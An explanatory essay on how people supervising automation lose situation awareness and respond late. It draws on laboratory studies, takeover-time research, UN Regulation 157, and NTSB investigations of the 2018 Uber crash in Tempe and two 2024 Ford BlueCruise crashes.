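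If people had stopped reading the screen, one would expect the reverse of this pattern, because they would have known fewer of the facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route compares distances, traffic and time and works out how they affect each other, while someone watching a program choose can read the same figures without needing to relate them. When the program fails, the person watching has to start that work from the beginning, when the decision is already due.

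The conclusion is plausible but indirect, since it rests on ruling out other causes rather than on measuring how actively people were thinking. Automation can also deprive operators of useful feedback. In an earlier series of experiments, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people were quicker to detect a change in how a simulated system responded when they steered it themselves than when they watched an autopilot steer it. A person with a hand on the control can feel a change as well as see it. Supervisors of remote vehicles neither feel the controls nor routinely make the decisions, so both causes may apply to them.

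Most of the extra decision time was probably interaction time rather than recognition delay, because an expert system that stops working is hard to overlook and participants likely already knew that they had to act. But poor comprehension can lengthen recognition delay when there is no clear signal of the failure, as it did for the survey-drone operator who attributed a rising position error to a hill.

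When an operator accepts an automated aid's mistake, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether they failed to check it or checked without taking in what they saw. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which participants did a simulated control task with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about half the participants followed it. Some people make this mistake because they never check. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review also discusses people who called up readings that contradicted an aid's diagnosis and accepted the diagnosis anyway, apparently without taking the readings in. An investigator who had only a record of where these people looked would conclude that they had been careful.

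In a control room, an operator who checks too seldom may need only an alarm or a reminder, but one who looks at a fault and explains it away needs practice at making the decisions, or a display that shows the automation's current goal and the reason for it. Complacency can contribute to both delays, since a person who trusts the automation has less reason to look and less reason to believe what they see when it conflicts with the program.

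### The cost of more automation

According to Chen and colleagues, people in Manzey and colleagues' experiment did worse when they had to return to manual control after using the highest level of automation. Manzey's team recommended medium levels wherever operators need to keep their manual skills. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested whether this is a general pattern in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

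They ranked the automation in each experiment by how much of the job it did. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and it can do more or less of each. A program that highlights a drone's rising position error has a low degree of automation. One that diagnoses a failing sensor has a higher degree, and one that also selects and flies a new route has the highest of the three.

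As the degree of automation rose, people performed better while the automation worked and generally had less workload, but they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when it failed. Researchers often call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the bigger the trees are, the harder they fall. The harm was most likely when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because people must relate the facts to a goal when they choose an action themselves, but don't have to when the automation chooses for them.

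The meta-analysis is stronger evidence than either of the small experiments that more automation is linked to worse handling of failures, but it is weaker evidence about delay. The experiments it combined measured performance after a failure in different ways, including errors as well as time, so the result cannot be converted into seconds. We also cannot tell from worse performance whether people noticed the failure late, misunderstood it or had lost practice at the task.

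Most of the experiments also used students or other people with little experience of the task. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator. They reported that they did not find it, and suggested that results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over to skilled work in a complex plant. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect.

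The disagreement matters because professional supervisors of vehicles resemble the nuclear operators in some respects and the students in others. Like the operators, they have training, procedures and colleagues that could help them recover after a failure. But a plant operator spends years learning how one plant behaves, while a fleet supervisor may know each vehicle only from a few minutes of attention at a time. Experienced air traffic controllers have also missed conflicts when an aid failed to flag them, so expertise does not reliably protect people from checking too rarely. It is less clear whether expertise better protects them from looking without understanding, since experts can also misread what they do not expect.

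## The fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car was about to hit something, but she spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down.

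*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car had recorded what its sensors detected and where its operator was looking, so the investigators could time the operator's delay far more precisely than is usual outside a laboratory.

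### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its class and earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Driving system | Operator |
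|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | About 44 mph | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects her about 350 feet ahead; class: vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Class: other; predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Class: vehicle; predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Class: vehicle; predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
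| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Class alternates between vehicle and other | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Class: bicycle; predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Class: bicycle; predicts travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Class: other, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Class: bicycle, in the car's path; treats a collision as imminent and holds back braking | Looking down |
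| About 1.0 | About 43 mph | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | Disengages when she steers | Turns the wheel left |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 mph | Disengaged | Brakes |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's class. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new, stationary object or as traffic moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

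Uber had deliberately programmed the one-second pause in braking because the software often raised false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check that a hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if its maximum permitted deceleration, 0.71 g, could still prevent a collision. By then, braking that hard could not prevent the crash, so the car sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

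### The machine's share and the operator's

The driving system alerted Vasquez 5.4 seconds after it first detected Herzberg. For the first 4.4 seconds it predicted Herzberg's path incorrectly, and for the last second it delayed braking. Vasquez looked down for about five seconds and started steering about one second after she looked up. She turned the wheel only 0.18 seconds after the alert, so she was probably reacting to what she saw rather than to the sound.

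These delays overlapped almost completely, so they cannot be added together or used to assign percentages of blame. For most of the last six seconds, neither the software nor the operator recognised the danger, and either could probably have prevented the collision by recognising it sooner.

Vasquez's recognition delay depends on when the car began to need her attention. Measured from the first radar detection, it was 4.6 seconds if she understood the danger as soon as she looked up, and 5.6 seconds if she understood it only as she turned the wheel. Measured from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car left a curve and Herzberg was entering the next lane, it was between 2.9 and 3.9 seconds. The simulated drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment waited for minutes, but they could circle safely until somebody noticed them.

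In Endsley's terms, the operator mainly failed at perception (level 1), because she did not look. The recordings cannot show whether she needed the final second to find Herzberg in the dark, to understand that the car was not going to stop, or to move her hands.

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. If she had responded equally quickly to an alert 5.6 seconds before the crash, she would have had 2.6 seconds left before impact. An alert at 1.2 seconds, when the software first treated a collision as imminent, would have come too late. This estimate relies on only one response to a different kind of warning, and no usable system could sound an alarm for every object it detects.

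### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Drivers on a curve tend to look along their own lane, so the investigators accepted that an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first. Once the car reached the straight road, 243 feet from the point of impact, she would have been within a driver's normal field of view. They calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time.

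That deadline looks too early. At 44 mph (19.7 m/s), with the 0.92 g of braking that police measured on that road, the stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.7^2}{2 \times 9.03} \approx 21.5 \text{ metres}$$

or about 70 feet. A car that holds its speed covers this distance in 1.1 seconds. The investigators appear to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the car takes to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers only half as much ground in that time as one that does not slow down. An attentive driver would therefore have had more than two and a half seconds to start braking, minus the fraction of a second that brakes take to reach full force. The correction strengthens the investigators' conclusion.

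However, a supervisor who sees someone in the road may wait to see whether the car will brake, when a driver would simply brake. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and the tablet beside Vasquez showed the route and the car's movement, but not how the software had classified anything. An attentive operator could have seen Herzberg without knowing that the software had predicted the wrong path for her, and any time spent waiting for the car to brake would have used up part of those two and a half seconds.

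The evidence on visibility also favours the investigators' conclusion, with some reservations. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found they could see much further than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but that officer was driving at 5 mph and knew where to look.

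### Why inattention was likely

Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the trip that ended in the crash, she was looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue about 23 minutes before the crash.

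According to the streaming company's records, the operator's account was playing a television show from 9:16 p.m. until a minute after the crash. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. The phone was out of the camera's view, so the conclusion that she was watching the show is based on the direction of her gaze and the streaming records. Because the show began before the car reached a public road, the vigilance decrement does not explain why she was looking away. The investigators also found no evidence of fatigue.

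In the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. She looked back at the road far more often than the runner-up in Hart's experiment checked his slow-moving vehicles, but hazards on a road develop much faster. Seven of her downward glances lasted at least three seconds, and one lasted 6.9 seconds.

Suppose a driver has 1.9 seconds to respond to a new hazard, as the investigators calculated. If she looks away for five seconds, she cannot avoid a hazard that appears in the first 3.1 seconds. On this basis, Vasquez's seven longest glances left her unable to avoid a new hazard for at least 11 seconds of the last three minutes, or about 6%. An operator can look away like this on many trips without harm, because hazards seldom appear at those moments.

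Uber had also removed several safeguards that might have caught her lapse:

- **A second operator.** Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded the car's behaviour on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have seen Herzberg, and would have made it harder to watch television.
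- **Volvo's emergency braking.** The car's own collision warning and automatic braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling slightly above the 43 mph up to which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function to work.
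- **Checks on operators.** Uber had a camera facing the driver's seat but seldom reviewed the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The company later acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the work would be for its drivers, according to Streetsblog USA.

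### The probable cause and its consequences

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It also cited Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

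The human factors website Visual Expert criticizes this account for leaving out the driving system's faults. The investigators described those faults in detail elsewhere, but their statement of probable cause puts the operator's failure first and mentions the software only as something she should have monitored. If the statement covers Uber's choice to delay the alert at all, it does so under inadequate risk assessment.

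Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause from its own system. The new software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the crash with this software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

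Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15, a Phoenix television station, reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

### Does loss of situation awareness explain the crash?

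Vasquez lost situation awareness, since she did not know that a woman was crossing in front of the car. Whether this explains the crash is disputed. Brenner (2016), writing for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, compares citing "loss of situation awareness" to saying that somebody died of a heart attack, which leaves open why the heart failed. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker goes further, saying that the phrase "explains nothing" because it only describes the gap between what investigators know now and what the operator knew then.

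In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticize such terms, using complacency as their main example. They argue that the terms replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could show them to be false, and that people apply them too widely. They would rather study what people do than infer their states of mind.

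The first criticism applies well to the NTSB's use of complacency. The camera recorded where Vasquez looked, but not how much she trusted the car. She may have looked away because she trusted it, was bored or wanted to see the programme. Evidence that she looked down for longer as her uneventful trips accumulated would support complacency, but the investigators reported her glances only for the final trip. They also cited Moray and Inagaki in support of complacency, although those researchers had warned against inferring it from missed failures alone.

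Their warning matters less here than in the gauge experiment, because no other part of Vasquez's job required her to look down for so long. By any reasonable standard, she checked the road too little. She was therefore complacent if complacency means checking too little, but that does not establish that trust was the cause.

The criticism about falsifiability is partly right. If Vasquez had watched the road throughout and still braked late, an investigator could have blamed comprehension or projection instead of perception, so some form of lost awareness can explain almost any late response. But the claim that she was not looking could be tested, because the camera footage would have shown if it was false. As for overuse, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, used "automation complacency" in a separate statement to explain both her glances at the phone and Uber's decision to remove the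 second operator. These may have a common cause, but a staffing decision by managers is very different from a lapse of attention.

Hindsight affects only part of the case against the operator, Vasquez. The calculation of what an attentive driver could have done starts from Herzberg's exact position, which nobody knew in advance. Vasquez's phone use can be judged without hindsight, because a supervisor who reviewed the recording before the crash could have seen that she was not watching the road.

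Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this criticism in 2008. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and that many experiments support the concept. Endsley (2015) argues in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that critics have misunderstood her model. The experiments give good reason to expect late responses from people who lack awareness, but nobody measured Vasquez's awareness in any of these ways. The only direct evidence of her awareness is where she looked, which Dekker and Hollnagel would also accept as a description of her behaviour.

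Vasquez was looking at a phone, which explains nearly all of the delay, so Endsley's levels add little here. They would have been more useful if she had seen Herzberg in time but wrongly assumed that the car would stop, because a record of her gaze would not have revealed that mistake.

Other researchers keep the concept but apply it to the whole system. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to Dekker, argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. A contributor to HindSight (2021), Eurocontrol's safety magazine, blames recent accidents partly on designers who did not consider what automation needed to tell its operators. The Tempe crash fits this criticism well, because the car detected an object 5.4 seconds before it alerted anyone. Endsley objects that a computer can hold information but cannot be aware of it. Under either view, an investigation that looked only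 for lost awareness in the operator would have missed the software's delay.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) returns to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that designers who automate a job leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and they routinely encountered such people, but its software did not properly account for them. That left a rare and urgent task to someone who might have nothing to do for most of the trip.

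## Drivers who must take back control

The Uber car in Tempe warned Rafaela Vasquez when it disengaged earlier in the trip, but gave her no useful warning about the woman crossing the road. Drivers of ordinary cars now face both situations. US regulators use a scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering body. A Level 2 car on this scale steers and controls its own speed while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. In a Level 3 car, the driver can read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request, a signal to resume control.

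Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the car's request to take over until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Without a request, it runs from the start of the event that needs a response, such as the car ahead swerving to reveal an obstacle. Takeover time therefore combines recognition delay with part of interaction time. A loud request should remove most of the recognition delay, because drivers no longer have to discover that they need to take over. They still have to find out why, and whether the next lane is clear.

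### Five seconds of warning or seven

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how much warning a distracted driver needs. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving driving simulator, on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h, and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no supervision. The participants did a visual search task on a tablet or on a screen in the centre console. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the right lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Half the participants were five seconds from the wreck and half were seven. The middle lane was free, but they had to check their mirrors and blind spot to know that.

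The researchers excluded four people who had already been paying attention to the road. They compared the other 28 with people who drove the same route manually and heard no tone.

| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking, mean (standard deviation) | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First steering, mean (standard deviation) | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
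| Peak acceleration after manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The tone got people's attention quickly. Gold and Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers given five and seven seconds' warning first looked at the road after 0.7 and 0.9 seconds, respectively, and touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8. If those figures also apply here, people braked about 1.4 seconds after looking up when they had five seconds' warning, and about 2.2 seconds after when they had seven. Most of the extra time taken by the seven-second group would then have come after they had looked at the road.

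Manual drivers in the five-second condition heard no tone and reacted after 1.23 seconds on average. That average comes from only four people, because the researchers left out a fifth who had changed lanes before the wreck was visible. Still, it suggests that an alert does not enable a distracted driver to react as quickly as someone who has been driving all along. The manual drivers already knew how fast they were going and roughly what was around them.

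People with less warning reacted sooner but, according to Gold and colleagues, less well. Three people in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most people who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot. However, peak acceleration did not differ significantly between the two warning times (p = 0.419), so the evidence that two extra seconds made the manoeuvres smoother is weaker than the evidence that automation made them rougher.

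It is less clear how much time a request saves compared with a silent failure. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In experiments that compared the two directly, a request shortened the mean takeover time by only 0.58 seconds. This probably understates the benefit, because the mean excludes drivers who never respond, and there are likely to be more of them without a request. Drivers also responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a light alone, although few studies made that comparison.

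### Steering takes longer to settle

A driver who has touched the brake may not have regained full control of the car. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a driving simulator, either at regular intervals or after the driver had been looking away from the road, then recorded drivers' steering and eye movements as they took back control.

Drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, whether the automation switched off at regular intervals or because they had looked away. Those in the regular-interval group looked at the centre of the road more steadily and, after about ten seconds, also steered more steadily. The other group's gaze kept shifting for some time.

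The difference between the conditions could arise because regular intervals let people prepare, or because the other condition was designed to catch people looking elsewhere. Under either explanation, the 35 to 40 seconds is not a recognition delay, because everyone knew they were driving. Unsteady steering is not necessarily dangerous, but it shows that a takeover time of two or three seconds measures only the start of the driver's recovery, and that a driver who met a demanding bend or a second hazard in the next half minute would still be adjusting.

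### Why the average is a poor safety margin

Most experiments put drivers under pressure. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) instead asked 26 people to resume control when nothing was wrong, as they might before leaving a motorway. The participants either read a newspaper or monitored the car until the request came. Those who were reading responded more slowly, and their response times varied more.

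At a simulated 70 mph, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advise designers to consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

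The driver who took 25.7 seconds, the slowest time, may not have needed that long. With no hazard ahead, a driver may sensibly fold up the newspaper, adjust the seat and check the mirrors before taking over. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they want to. In their meta-analysis, drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer on average. The mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

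The 520 means in the meta-analysis averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation measures how much the means varied between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers, so it can't be used to work out how many drivers would be too slow.

To estimate that number, one needs the spread among individuals and an assumption about its shape. A log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, is a reasonable choice for reaction times. If the mean is $m$ and the standard deviation is $s$, the share of drivers who take longer than the available time $B$ is

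$$P(T > B) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln B - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

with

$$\sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In Gold and colleagues' seven-second group, drivers took a mean of 3.65 seconds to start steering, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds. At that spread, about 1 driver in 46 would start steering only after reaching the wreck, even though the mean leaves more than three seconds to spare. For braking, with a mean of 3.10 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.66, the figure is about 1 in 28,000. The means differ by only half a second, but the estimated risks differ by a factor of about 600. Neither estimate is reliable, because 13 drivers are too few to show how the slowest driver in a thousand would react, which a manufacturer with a million cars on the road would need to know.

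The mean is still useful for comparing designs. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean and the standard deviation, so a design that shortens the mean usually also narrows the spread. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results cannot establish how much warning is safe.

Published average takeover times probably understate how long drivers would take in a first real emergency, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, and drivers responded about a second sooner the second time they had to take over. Almost all the studies used simulators, which could have the opposite effect, since people may respond more slowly when a delay has no real consequences. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time.

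### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets requirements for cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision. When such a car issues a takeover request, it must keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond. If the driver does not respond, the car starts slowing to a stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though it can start sooner after a severe failure. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the car must issue the request early enough to stop beforehand if nobody takes over.

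| Measure | Time |
|---|---|
| First braking by distracted drivers (Gold and colleagues) | 2.1 or 3.1 s on average |
| Takeover across 129 studies (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.7 s on average |
| Minimum wait before the car starts to stop (Regulation 157) | 10 s |
| Takeover with no urgency (Eriksson and Stanton) | 1.9 to 25.7 s |
| Steering becomes stable (Merat and colleagues) | 35 to 40 s |

Ten seconds is well above the averages, but the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken longer. A late response matters less than it would have in Gold and colleagues' simulator, where the car would have hit the wreck if the driver did nothing. A car that follows the regulation is supposed to stop if the driver does not respond, and to brake by itself if a collision is imminent. Safety therefore no longer depends only on the driver's reaction time, although stopping in a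 motorway lane has its own dangers.

The ten seconds help less when a driver takes over quickly. A driver can grab the wheel after two seconds and be responsible for the car from then on, even though their steering may take another half minute to settle. The regulation lets the car check that the driver is attentive before it hands over, for example from the direction of their gaze, but includes no comparable check on whether they have understood the traffic around them.

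### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

An experiment at Volvo Cars showed how much that difference can matter. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*) had 106 employees supervise a test car on a closed track in Sweden. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the vehicle in front swerved round an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the participant about three seconds to respond. The obstacle had also been briefly visible on a bend, 14 seconds before the test car reached it.

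In the first of three experiments, 30 people received brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders to look at the road. More than a third looked away for over eight seconds at a time, including periods with their eyes closed. The longest lasted 39.6 seconds, and one person was asleep when an obstacle appeared. The car braked automatically, and only one participant began steering before it did.

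For the other 76 people, the car did not brake for the obstacle. The 16 in the second experiment read in a manual that they were responsible for safety, and received reminders when they looked away too much. The 60 in the third also had about half an hour of training, in which they were told explicitly that the car would not detect objects on the road and that they had to brake or steer round them. Half of them also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

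| Experiment | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The reminders got people to look at the road and hold the wheel, but the reminders about hands did not reduce crashes. Groups of 15 are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the results show that neither precaution comes close to guaranteeing a response.

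Many of those who crashed said that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. One had been about to steer round the bag but held back "because I thought the car would steer away from the bag". In Endsley's terms, this is mainly a failure of projection (level 3). The driver had seen the bag and knew what it was, but wrongly predicted what the car would do. The prediction was based on a wrong mental model of the automation, which the driver held despite explicit training to the contrary. Half an hour of faultless automated driving seems to have influenced the driver's expectations more than the training presentation did.

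The third experiment supports this explanation less clearly. Of the 16 people who crashed, 6 glanced away from the road during the last five seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who did not crash, so inattention may have contributed to some crashes. The second experiment gives clearer evidence, because all five people who crashed looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. Several participants also said they had not noticed the obstacle on the bend, although their eyes had been on the road at the time. For them, perception (level 1) failed first, and they lost about 11 seconds in which they could have prepared.

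People who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, and the others at 3.8. But they gave these ratings after the event, when trust was also a convenient explanation for not having acted. Three people in the third experiment said they had realised early that they needed to act. If they remembered correctly, lost awareness does not explain their crashes. Some participants may also have thought that a collision would do no harm, because they were on a test track with two researchers on board and the other car was inflatable. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how often this would happen on real roads.

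The experiment measured crashes, not when each driver realised that the car would not respond. For drivers who said they realised too late, the results show only that they had too little of the final three seconds left to avoid the obstacle. An alarm when the obstacle appeared might have helped these drivers, even though they were already looking at it, by contradicting their expectation that the car would respond.

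A more recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also found that the delay can arise after the driver has looked at the hazard. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with hands-off automation than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard fully developed. The study found only one significant difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, and the researchers suspect it arose by chance. These results are consistent with drivers waiting to see what the car will do, although a driver whose hands are off the wheel also needs longer to act on a decision.

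### Two fatal crashes with Ford BlueCruise

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles on American highways and killed three people. According to the NTSB's final report on both crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

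The cars gave their drivers no useful warning of the obstacle. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because signs and bridges could cause false alarms. Its emergency braking could in principle respond at any speed, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect such a system to recognise a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Uber had delayed its car's braking in Tempe because of a similar concern about false alarms, and both designs relied more on the driver to notice real hazards as a result.

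At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio when his car hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the stopped car for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds.

The Ford had alerted its driver to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Both alerts were about where he was looking, not about the Honda. In the last five seconds he glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and spent the other four seconds looking at the central screen, where he was probably following directions to a charging station. He looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all".

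The NTSB concluded that he had enough time to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. Twelve seconds overstates how long he had, because seeing a car is not the same as seeing that it has stopped. At night on an open road, the main cue is looming, the growth of the car's image as it gets closer. For a vehicle of width $W$ at distance $d$, approached at speed $v$, the image grows at a rate of roughly

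$$\dot{\theta} = \frac{Wv}{d^2}$$

Hoffmann and Mortimer estimated in the 1990s that drivers can judge how fast they are closing on a vehicle only once its width in their view grows by about 0.003 radians per second. A car 1.75 metres wide, approached at 33.4 m/s, reaches that rate at about 140 metres, 4.2 seconds before impact. Stopping from that speed at 1 g takes about 57 metres, so a driver who relied on this widening alone would have had about 2.5 seconds to start braking. The Honda's lights, which were probably on, could have alerted the driver sooner. The investigators' conclusion looks sound, since the driver of a car ahead avoided the Honda by changing lanes, but there was much less time to respond than the clear view suggests.

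His brief glances still gave him little protection. The investigators cite a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in which people watched very short clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. Stopped cars on a nearly empty highway are even rarer than the hazards in those clips.

On 3 March 2024, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. Her car hit a stationary Hyundai. The Hyundai's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota, and both men died. Her car triggered a collision warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react.

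The car recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a photograph it took two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The investigators tested this position and found that the system classified a driver looking at a phone there as looking at the road. She therefore probably never perceived the stopped cars, so her delay belongs at level 1 rather than at level 3 with the Volvo participants who watched the obstacle and did nothing.

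She could have seen the Hyundai for at most about five seconds, and another car, which swerved out of the way in front of her, may have blocked her view for part of that time. Assuming an unobstructed view and braking at 1 g, she had about 3.3 seconds to start braking at 72 mph, compared with 6.9 seconds at the speed limit. She had also been drinking, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08. A driver in that condition, at that speed and with a phone in her hand, could easily have crashed without any automation, so this case is weak evidence of how much BlueCruise added to the delay.

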